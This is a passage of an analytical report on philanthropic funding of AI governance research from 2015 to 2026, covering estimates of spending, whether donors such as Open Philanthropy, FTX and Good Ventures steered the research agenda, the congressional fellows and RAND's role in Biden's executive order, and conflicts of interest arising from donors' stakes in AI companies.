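| Open Philanthropy to RAND, April 2023: $5.5 million | All | All | 2023–24 |
| Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund: $23.3 million | 80% | All | 2017–22 |
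| MacArthur to Data & Society: $4.76 million | All | All | 2014–24 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: £1 million a year | All | All | 2016–23 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute: £1 million a year | All | All | 2018–23 |
| AI2050: $25 million a year | None | 20% | 2022–23 |

The estimate counts only two of the Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative grants, both to CSET's CyberAI programme. It counts 80 per cent of the ethics fund, the share that went to academic institutions, because some of the other recipients were campaigners or journalists. It counts 20 per cent of AI2050 because two of its ten problems are clearly about governance, which is a crude way to guess how it spent its money.

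The estimate leaves out some funding that a broader count might include. The largest omission is the ten foundations' $200 million from 2023, which nobody outside the foundations can break down by grant or year. The estimate also omits fellowships for government staff, the European AI & Society Fund (whose grantees mostly campaign), and Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which has no usable budget figure. Smaller omissions are the Long-Term Future Fund, most of Muehlhauser's mixed grants, and individual grants of $300,000 or less outside the lists above.

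### The range for each year

These are the results of the new calculation, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| 2016 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| 2017 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 6.0 to 7.3 |
| 2018 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 7.6 to 8.9 |
| 2019 | 0.5 to 3.0 | 17.9 to 21.2 |
| 2020 | 1.4 to 3.8 | 20.7 to 23.9 |
| 2021 | 0.9 to 3.4 | 25.2 to 28.4 |
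| 2022 | 2.6 to 17.5 | 27.3 to 47.9 |
| 2023 | 4.1 to 20.5 | 30.8 to 52.2 |
| Total | 13 to 53 | 139 to 194 |

The decimals let readers check the sums, but the real uncertainty is wider than these ranges. The broad range for 2016 looks precise because the two cases differ by only $0.4 million that year, but a foundation missing from both could easily add more than that.

Strategy spending provides a partial check on the narrow range for 2016, which is $0.8 million to $1.1 million. If this spending was about $0.88 million in 2015 and then grew by 20 per cent, it reached about $1.05 million, which is within the range. The agreement is partly luck, because the Centre for Effective Altruism counted strategy research that had little to do with policy.

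The low case is probably too low for 2019 and 2021, and the high case is probably closer to the truth in both years. The low case gives about $0.5 million for the whole narrow field in 2019, although Dafoe's team at Oxford was already substantial. It gives $0.9 million for 2021, but GovAI raised $3.8 million that year, partly from donors whose grants the low case excludes.

The high case for 2022 and 2023 is less trustworthy because most of the increase comes from assuming that a quarter of the FTX and Survival and Flourishing Fund money went to governance, and that all the research on AI trends counts as governance research. An increase is still plausible, since Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy and governance in this period.

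### What moves the total most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new totals for 2015 to 2023, in millions of dollars.

| Change | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 13 to 53 | 139 to 194 |
| Treat CSET as work on catastrophic risk | 82 to 123 | 139 to 194 |
| Count CSET's grants in their award years | 13 to 53 | 170 to 226 |
| Add the governance share of the OpenAI grant | 23 to 80 | 149 to 221 |
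| Leave out the FTX Future Fund | 13 to 45 | 139 to 186 |

The narrow total depends most on how CSET is classified. If grants are classified by the funder's reasons, CSET could fairly be included, and donors worried about catastrophe spent at least $82 million on governance research. Classifying the same grants by the subject of the papers lowers the minimum to $13 million.

CSET has this effect because a few very large grants dominate the field. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was about $1.67 million, more than six times the median. In a test prompted by a comment on *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, grant sizes were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. A wrong decision about one large grant can therefore distort an estimate far more than missing dozens of small ones.

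### Grants that nobody published

Some recipients ask funders not to publish their grants, so published records omit some spending. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly gives small grants to individuals and small groups, recommended $13.0 million between January 2022 and April 2023. About 11 per cent of that, $1.41 million, went to 52 grantees who asked for their grants not to be reported publicly.

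If every funder in the narrow estimate had withheld the same share, the range would rise to about $14 million to $60 million. Other funders may have withheld a different share, however. An individual changing careers has more reason to want privacy than a university does, but one wealthy donor who gives privately could give more than those 52 grants combined. The estimate leaves out GovAI's anonymous donor of 2021, for example. The problem has continued, and *AI safety funder bulletin* treats the 2025 total for non-public AI safety grants as unknown.

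Published records can also overstate spending. In the second half of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund approved three grants, worth $102,000 in total, from which the recipients later withdrew, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (*December 2021*). The fund distributed about $2.1 million in that period, so counting approvals would overstate its spending by about 5 per cent. The unspent part of the Future of Humanity Institute's 2018 grant is a much larger example. The high case counts 35 per cent of the whole grant as governance spending, but some of that spending probably never happened.

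## Did funders steer the research agenda?

Donors paid for much of the research on AI governance, but they steered it only if researchers would otherwise have studied different questions or reached different conclusions. Timnit Gebru's claim that effective altruism was driving the agenda could be true in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

### Four ways that money can steer research

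| Way of steering | How it works | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to fund | Some researchers can hire and publish while others leave the field | Equally good applicants fare differently depending on whether they share the funder's view |
| Limiting what is eligible | A call for proposals rules out some subjects | The published rules, and excluded projects that found no other funder |
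| Training the next cohort | Courses and fellowships teach newcomers the funder's view of the problem | Fellows later hold different views from similar applicants whom the programme rejected |
| Anticipation | Researchers guess what the funder wants and adjust their plans | Private drafts or messages, or a change of subject just before an application |

Eligibility rules are the easiest form of influence to document because funders publish them. The hardest is anticipation, when a researcher drops a question because a funder might dislike it. There is no rejected application to find, and the researcher may sincerely believe that the question was dull anyway.

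Even if research on catastrophic risk clearly grows after a large donor enters the field, the growth alone does not show what caused it. The donor may have drawn researchers away from other subjects, or given more resources to people who already worried about catastrophe. An outside event, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, may also have changed the minds of both donors and researchers.

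These explanations predict different patterns in what researchers studied. If money redirected researchers, their topics should have changed after a grant and perhaps changed back when it ended. If donors found people who already agreed with them, the topics should have stayed the same while the groups grew. If events were responsible, unfunded researchers should have changed topics at about the same time as funded ones.

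A donor can also shift a field's focus without changing anyone's mind. In a hypothetical field of 20 AI governance researchers, 5 study catastrophic risk and 15 study ethics. If a donor pays for 15 more posts on catastrophic risk, and people who already care about the subject fill them, the share of researchers studying it rises from 25 to 57 per cent. Funders can therefore answer the charge that they corrupted researchers by showing that their grantees already held these views, but this doesn't rebut the charge that they shaped the field.

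### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has measured how readily medical researchers change topics to get funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets many applicants propose their own topics but also issues calls for work on narrow subjects such as opioid abuse therapy or children's brain tumours. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes calls that each set aside about $2 million to $3 million.

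Myers first asked whether winning such a grant changed what scientists did. Winners might differ from losers in other ways, so he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

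Myers then estimated how much money it would take for scientists to change direction. For each funding call, he measured how similar its aims were to a scientist's earlier publications, and looked at how much money was on offer and who applied. If scientists ignore a well-funded call on an unfamiliar subject but apply to a smaller one close to their own work, he can infer how much they dislike changing subject. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, far more than any common NIH grant provides.

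The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that both money and similarity affected who applied, but similarity mattered much more. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

An early abstract of Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, reproduced in a 2018 Marginal Revolution post of the same name, estimates that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That shift is small. In an online appendix, Myers gives the example of an economist who has just written about the advantages of size in drug discovery. The possible next projects include the effects of Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, on drug companies' research. All of them still concern pharmaceutical research, so the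 shift is much smaller than a move from studying biased hiring software to studying human extinction.

In the published version of the study, however, Myers (2020) found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. A call for proposals can therefore work well by attracting productive scientists, even if it persuades few others to change subject.

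In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) found a similar result across all the main fields of science. They offered American professors a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic amount, about 15 to 30 per cent, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham concluded that grant design affects who applies more than what the winners do. However, the professors could spend the imaginary money on any project, so the study did not directly test grants that restrict the subject.

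The dollar figures probably don't apply to policy research. A biomedical laboratory may have several instruments that cost more than $100,000 each, whereas a political scientist who wants to study AI chips mostly needs time to read and people to interview. Many governance researchers also lack permanent posts and have no equivalent of the NIH's open competition for grants, so refusing a funder's topic could mean leaving the field. Both differences should make governance researchers easier to steer than biomedical scientists.

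But policy scholars also have training, tastes and reputations that tie them to a subject. A lawyer who has spent ten years on bail reform will not easily become an authority on export controls. Myers's general finding that researchers respond most readily to money for work close to their own probably applies to them too. It gives some support to Open Philanthropy's worry that academics would relabel existing work to win the Future of Life Institute's small grants. It also makes training students a more promising way to change a field than redirecting established scholars, since students have much less earlier work to give up.

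### What recipients studied before and after

A proper test would compare many grantees' publications before and after their grants, alongside those of similar researchers who did not receive grants. No such comparison seems to exist for AI governance grants, but a few cases give some idea of what it might show.

| Field | Recipient and funder | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Paul Scharre at the think tank CNAS, funded by Open Philanthropy in 2020 | Managing AI competition without accidents (2019) | Support for licensing advanced AI |
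| Security | CSET, funded by Hewlett in 2019 | AI and national security | A new programme on AI and cybersecurity |
| Catastrophic risk | Allan Dafoe's group, funded partly by Open Philanthropy from 2017 | Global politics of AI, at Yale | The same subject at Oxford, with more staff |
| Catastrophic risk | Future of Humanity Institute, funded by the insurer Amlin from 2013 | Humanity's long-term prospects | An added project on insurers that rely on the same models |
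| Ethics | AI Now, funded by Ford from 2019 | Bias, data collection and healthcare | Concentrated power in the technology industry |

In security, Open Philanthropy mostly found people who were already working on related problems. Scharre's 2019 writing, which is on Luke Muehlhauser's list of useful governance work, came before the two grants for Scharre's own research. Andrew Lohn co-wrote a study of AI and nuclear weapons in 2018, two years before the report on assurance that Open Philanthropy funded. Scharre's later support for licensing could reflect the grants, but by 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also urging Congress to require licences, and his company hardly depended on Open Philanthropy. Hewlett's grant did add a subject to CSET's work, though CSET may already have wanted to study it.

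Open Philanthropy's funding of Dafoe's group is a good example of a donor enlarging an existing agenda. The group's members had already been studying the politics of AI, mostly for little or no pay, so they can't have chosen the subject for the money. Amlin's sponsorship is the clearest case of a sponsor changing what a catastrophic-risk institute studied, and it drew the institute away from its main interests.

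The ethics funders sometimes chose the subjects themselves. The 2017 fund concentrated its anchor institutions' work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. But GovAI spent its grant from the same fund on research that fit its existing agenda. AI Now's interests changed more, but the AI industry also changed enormously over those eight years. Ford may have followed AI Now's interests rather than shaped them.

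Muehlhauser's list, which he did not limit to work his employer had funded, is another partial check. At least five of the nine entries feature people or organisations that had received Open Philanthropy money by 2020, including CSET, the Wilson Center, Lohn and OpenAI. The list also includes Ashmore and colleagues' work on assurance and MacroPolo's data on strategic questions such as the AI workforce, but Muehlhauser does not say who paid for either.

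The overlap could mean that Open Philanthropy created much of the useful work. It could equally mean that its staff funded people whose work they already admired, or that Muehlhauser judged projects his employer had backed more favorably. He does not mark which entries were funded, so the list can't show which explanation is right. It does show that he valued work on chips, military competition and assurance even when it came from people with no interest in transformative AI. People had ordinary reasons to study those subjects, and some would have done so without him.

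The release of ChatGPT probably explains part of the turn towards policy after 2022, since funders and researchers changed direction at the same time. But donors may have influenced such events too. Open Philanthropy had helped to fund ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, in 2017. It also gave $5.2 million in late 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public letter in May 2023 warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Many AI researchers and executives signed the letter. They may have been sincere, but their warning might have reached fewer people without that money.

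### A community that trains its own experts

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, is the most developed account of how training and shared ideas can steer a field. They argue that the communities they describe have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates and takes a job at an AI company, where she reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. The people who advise her on her career also help to define the problem it is meant to solve, though nobody orders her to believe anything.

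A forecast that dangerous AI will arrive soon can make safety research seem more urgent, which attracts students and donors to the community, and some of those students later produce forecasts. Ahmed and her co-authors say that large donations, such as those from the FTX Future Fund, strengthened the community and widened its influence. They think outsiders need to understand the community's culture to evaluate its claims.

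Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism, that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths. University departments can be insular too, and economists and doctors also train their successors, advise them on careers and reward work that fits the field's standards.

Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their study cannot show whether the AI safety community is unusually closed. They also trace that community back to the early 2000s, well before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, so donors enlarged it but did not invent its ideas. Those ideas may be true even if they spread through friends and fellowships.

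Some ethics researchers make a broader charge about money in computer science. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued in their introduction to a journal issue on AI and power that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what researchers can say in mainstream publications. If so, researchers presumably learn to anticipate rejection and avoid some claims. But a general complaint cannot show how often this happens, or whether charitable grants have the same effect as industry money.

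### The congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which criticized Open Philanthropy's influence in the capital. It reported that Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow went directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law.

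The critics Bordelon quoted thought the fellows would direct Congress towards distant dangers and away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said this would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. She also argued that licences would protect the largest AI companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most capable models would burden those same companies, not smaller ones. He also said that many of the funder's policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

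David Skaggs, a former chair of the congressional ethics office's board, objected to the arrangement itself because he thought paying fellows through Horizon hid their ties to Open Philanthropy. He wanted full disclosure. Levine answered that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon's founders were working as its consultants. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices.

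Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, and Open Philanthropy had published the original grant, so Lazzaro's (2023) description in Fortune of an organisation "covertly wielding influence" is too strong. Skaggs still has a point, because a member of the public reading a bill would not know who paid the person who helped draft it.

In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, which complicates the denials about screening. It also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Applicants could reasonably have read this as a hint about what to emphasise, or as a promise that their views did not matter. Horizon's later page on the fellowship omitted the wording.

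Young's office said its fellow mostly dealt with biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chipmaking. Heinrich's office said that the senator decided policy and that senior staff supervised his fellow. Bordelon established that people with this funding were close to the drafting of AI laws, but he did not identify a clause that any fellow had changed to suit Open Philanthropy.

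In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a sceptical researcher called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". I think this is the more persuasive complaint.

 

A senator can ignore a fellow's advice, but if the fellow is the only person in the office who understands AI, the senator will hear mostly about the problems the fellow considers important. Civil-rights groups were starting to build their own network in 2023, but Raji thought it had far less money and coordination.

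### RAND and the executive order

RAND's influence on policy is easier to document. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at Omidyar Network. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said this was because the plan was unfinished.

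In December, Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that RAND had also helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most powerful systems. A summary of Politico's reporting, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI* (2023), called RAND's researchers "a driving force" behind that requirement and noted that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. About $10 million of this was for biosecurity, a separate subject that overlaps with AI.

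A critical letter to RAND from the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI. The letter adds that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in 2023. RAND described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND spokesperson Hiday defended the work as part of RAND's usual job of researching important topics and sharing the results.

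Liberty Nation, citing Politico, quotes an AI researcher who thought RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation". CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy* reports that a RAND employee told a staff meeting in October that the link with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity. Hiday said that month that the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis.

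RAND clearly influenced the order, but Open Philanthropy may not have influenced RAND's advice. The timing suggests that its money did not produce the licensing plan. Open Philanthropy's first gift for Jason Matheny's AI work at RAND came in April 2023, when Alstott had already shown his plan to dozens of staff. Alstott and Matheny had also worked together in the Biden White House before either advised Congress from RAND. Open Philanthropy probably funded them because it trusted their judgement, and the money then helped them do more of what they already wanted to do.

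The same difficulty arises with officials who once worked at CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Senator Ted Cruz accused funded fellows of shaping policy to benefit their funders, but cautions that Matheny's and Ben Buchanan's ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions.

### How much of the charge holds up

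There are documented cases of funders steering the research agenda through eligibility rules and their choice of grantees. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals excluded governance work without major relevance to catastrophic risk, and the 2017 ethics fund chose subjects for its largest recipients. Coefficient Giving also acknowledges that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. These choices determined which groups could hire and which projects went ahead with the donors' money. Their effect on the whole field is less certain, because some rejected researchers will have found other funders.

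Training has plausibly steered the field. Fellowships and courses reach people before they have settled on a subject, when, Myers's results suggest, changing direction should be easiest. But many of them applied because they already cared about AI risk, and nobody has shown how their views would have developed without the training.

It is unproven that researchers adapted their work to what they expected funders to want, though it would be surprising if none ever did. Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with its staff's perspective would probably help them, which gave ambitious researchers an obvious reason to adapt. There is no good evidence of how many did. None of the cases above shows a funder dictating a conclusion to a researcher.

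Coefficient Giving could test some of this with its own records. It could compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, much as Myers did, and ask outside researchers to examine what each group published over the next five years. If the two groups studied similar questions but the funded one published more, the grants mostly helped researchers do more of the work they were already interested in. The comparison would not show whether applicants had changed their topics to suit the funder before applying, since both groups would have written their proposals with the same funder in mind. To detect that, the researchers would also need to compare the applicants' work from before and after the call opened in July 2024.

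## Dependence on a few donors and on AI company wealth

Donors can damage a research field without trying to influence its conclusions, by losing their money, losing interest, or owning shares in companies that the research might lead governments to restrict. AI governance researchers have faced all three problems since 2022.

Having one dominant donor also has advantages, most obviously speed. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team concluded that the field was short of money and people rather than useful research questions. It changed its approval process to move faster, and its grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Ten foundations would probably have taken longer to agree. A single donor can also support work that others find strange, as AI risk seemed to many people in 2015. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects working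 with more donors to tempt his staff to be more cautious.

Having more donors also raises the chance that one of them will fund something harmful. A participant in the forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures* thought that FTX's rapid grants had paid for some bad projects and hurt effective altruism's reputation. The participant also thought that nobody can easily restrain such grants when the money comes from many donors.

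### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund was a second very large donor for researchers worried about catastrophic risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of the fund's money, and three of his colleagues also made major contributions. When it launched that February, the fund said it planned to give at least $100 million that year and could in principle give up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included AI, pandemics and relations between great powers. A very small team had to judge the about 1,700 applications to its first open call.

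The fund made grants worth around $100 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on it. An outside count puts its AI safety grants at about $32 million by August. If a quarter of that went to governance, the fund supplied about $8 million, nearly half of the high estimate of funding for all governance research on catastrophic risk in 2022.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Staff at the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that it would probably not honour many of its commitments (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, some researchers at leading universities never received the money they had been promised, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. One doctoral student at Cambridge dropped out.

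Grantees who had already been paid also risked having to return the money. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* explains that a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed. In February 2023, FTX asked people it had paid to return the money by the end of the month. The deadline for claims against grantees did not pass until November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, so a cautious grantee might have kept money in reserve for two years.

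The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a technical safety group, decided to return its $1.25 million grant. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. It paid the money back in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. The decision was fairly easy for ARC, which had spent little of the grant and had other willing donors. ARC recognised that the choice was harder for groups that had already spent their money.

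There is much less evidence about governance groups. The closest case is a team of about five at Rethink Priorities that studied large projects for reducing existential risk and, as a secondary aim, which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. Zhang (2022), who led the team, reports in *What Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team did in 2022* that it had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023. But when FTX collapsed, the team had completed only 13 of 20 planned short studies, and it began to reconsider its whole strategy because donors were much less interested in very large projects. Losing a donor can therefore change a team's research even if its salaries are safe. The collapse was only part of the reason here, since the team had already started to prefer smaller projects.

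### Why a second donor gave limited protection

Open Philanthropy could not simply replace FTX's funding. Holden Karnofsky's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a pause, which he hoped would last about a month, on most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments and avoid costly disruption to its main grantees. It would also raise its standards for funding, partly because it would have more applicants and partly because its available capital had fallen, along with shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company.

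Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money or wanted to return it. It later recorded $753,162 for individuals who needed to change careers, and listed its support for affected organisations separately. Some readers of Karnofsky's post thought Open Philanthropy should spend more for the next year, since the people and ideas were still there and each dollar should now achieve more. Others replied that FTX's approval was a poor reason to rescue a project.

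FTX collapsed in the same year that technology shares fell, so researchers' two largest sources of money shrank together. A research group that needs $2 million a year, for example, might rely on donors who each have a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing completely in any year.

| Source of the $2 million | Chance of losing all of it | Chance of losing half |
|---|---|---|
| One donor | 10% | 0% |
| Two equal donors whose fortunes are unrelated | 1% | 18% |
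| Two equal donors who always withdraw together | 10% | 0% |

The group's expected income is $1.8 million in every row. The second donor protects the group only if the two donors have different reasons to withdraw, which is not the case if both own technology shares.

Counting organisations can also exaggerate how many independent donors there are. Fortune (2022) reported that $15 million of FTX's money went to Longview, an organisation that advises wealthy donors. Longview's advisers, according to its website, included Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who also advised the Future Fund. A researcher supported by both Longview and the Future Fund might have thought they had two sources of money.

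### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave some smaller areas and stop adding new causes for the time being. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. It said that it had expanded too fast for its leaders to engage with everything it funded, and that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good. Good Ventures made this decision without Open Philanthropy's staff. The affected grantees lost its support despite Open Philanthropy's hundreds of pages of reasoning about which causes matter.

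Dustin Moskovitz gave his reasons in the forum discussion. He considered attention, energy and political influence scarcer than money, and he felt responsible for what his grantees did. He also worried about retribution for his political work that year. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. These are reasonable grounds for a private person to stop giving, but a research group can do little about them by improving its research.

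For AI policy grantees, the clearest loss was in work with the political right. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2024) confirmed in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself a suitable funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He thought this should have little practical effect because other donors had millions of dollars available for it, perhaps tens of millions, and his team had found few groups good enough to recommend after years of searching.

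Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed. Lightcone had lost access to Good Ventures' money. He argued that the restriction discouraged people from starting conservative groups, which would make good applicants scarce. Both could be right, because a donor's own restrictions may be part of the reason it finds few applicants. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

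Other donors replaced some of the money. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures, and had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them to catastrophic risk work in the previous year. Some of it went to groups that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. But these donors turned down most individual recommendations, so a grantee could not count on them.

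Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures still made more than 90 per cent of the grants that Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024, though he thought the share might be much lower in AI governance. Coefficient Giving's later figures suggest that other donors supplied about 15 per cent of its total that year and 20 per cent in 2025. His estimate therefore looks too high if all of those donors' money is counted. But he wanted to exclude money they would have given anyway, and nobody has published enough data to calculate the share on that basis.

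### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

The table gives outside estimates, compiled in the summer of 2026, of what the largest funders spend on AI safety broadly, including technical research as well as governance.

| Funder or adviser | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
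| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds and investments |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 76 per cent of the five funders' money in 2025 and will supply about 58 per cent in 2026, even though its spending will more than double. Macroscopic had already supported GovAI in 2021 under its earlier name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

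The forecasts for 2026 are uncertain. Longview's comes from doubling the growth in a total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. One very large gift could account for much of that rise. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million forecast for AI safety is a guess at how much of that will go to the field. In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because he would rather have staff help found organisations that could use much more money later. The $1 billion mentioned in Coefficient Giving's hiring post therefore looks more like an ambition than a firm budget.

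How much of this is for governance is hard to tell. Subtracting Coefficient Giving's $157 million of technical grants from its $400 million leaves $243 million, but that remainder also includes field-building and some work on other catastrophic risks. The two figures may also cover different sets of grants, since the technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025 and the public lists behind the $400 million contain only 226 altogether. If just a quarter of the remainder paid for governance research, that would be about $61 million, around three times the high estimate for all governance research on catastrophic risk in 2023.

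The OpenAI Foundation's safety programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Governance research might fit within any of these areas, but so far the foundation has not made it a separate priority.

Anthropic's founders and employees could soon become donors on a similar scale. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy. Hundreds of employees choosing their own causes would be a more varied group than one married couple. But most of their wealth would depend on the same company, so their giving could rise and fall together.

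### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Open Philanthropy's oldest tie to an AI company was its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, when Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later became Anthropic's president.

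Disclosure let outsiders judge the grant, but it left the same people in charge. A funder with a board seat may also become reluctant to admit that the company is doing harm. Anyone who thinks OpenAI made AI development faster and more reckless will see the grant as a case of sign uncertainty that turned out badly. A defender could reply that $30 million was a small part of what OpenAI eventually raised.

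Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, and FTX invested in 2022. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, including its $500 million investment in Anthropic. FTX's leaders therefore put roughly 15 times as much into Anthropic as their charitable fund gave to AI safety.

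A donor with shares in Anthropic might avoid funding research that could lower their value, or might favour rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Moskovitz has moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he should not profit from it personally. That addresses personal gain but leaves a less obvious conflict of interest. If a charitable fund owns $1 billion of shares and a new regulation reduces their price by 20 per cent, the fund has $200 million less for future grants. Someone who believes those grants will prevent a catastrophe could oppose the regulation for unselfish reasons.

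Muehlhauser answered that the groups Open Philanthropy supports regularly propose policies that nearly all the leading AI companies seem to oppose, and often criticise those companies in public. He thinks they should do so more. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy does not simply protect Anthropic, though it comes from the funder. He also acknowledged that some organisations prefer donors with no ties to AI companies, and said Open Philanthropy sometimes helped them find such funding.

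Tallinn's main safeguard is the S-process, but he has the final say over the grants, and the process has no obvious way to correct for his investments. His stated priorities are more reassuring because they include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of his shares.

The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie to an AI company. Nearly all its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which was about a quarter of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The foundation also appoints the company's board, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. In principle, these powers let it put safety ahead of profit, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, runs the foundation's programme that covers AI safety, so a researcher who wanted to study whether the foundation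 really controls OpenAI would have to ask him for funding or find another source.

Eric Schmidt's investments raise a similar problem for his think tank. None of these cases shows that a donor rejected a project to protect a share price, but such a decision would be hard to detect because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason.

### What would make researchers less dependent

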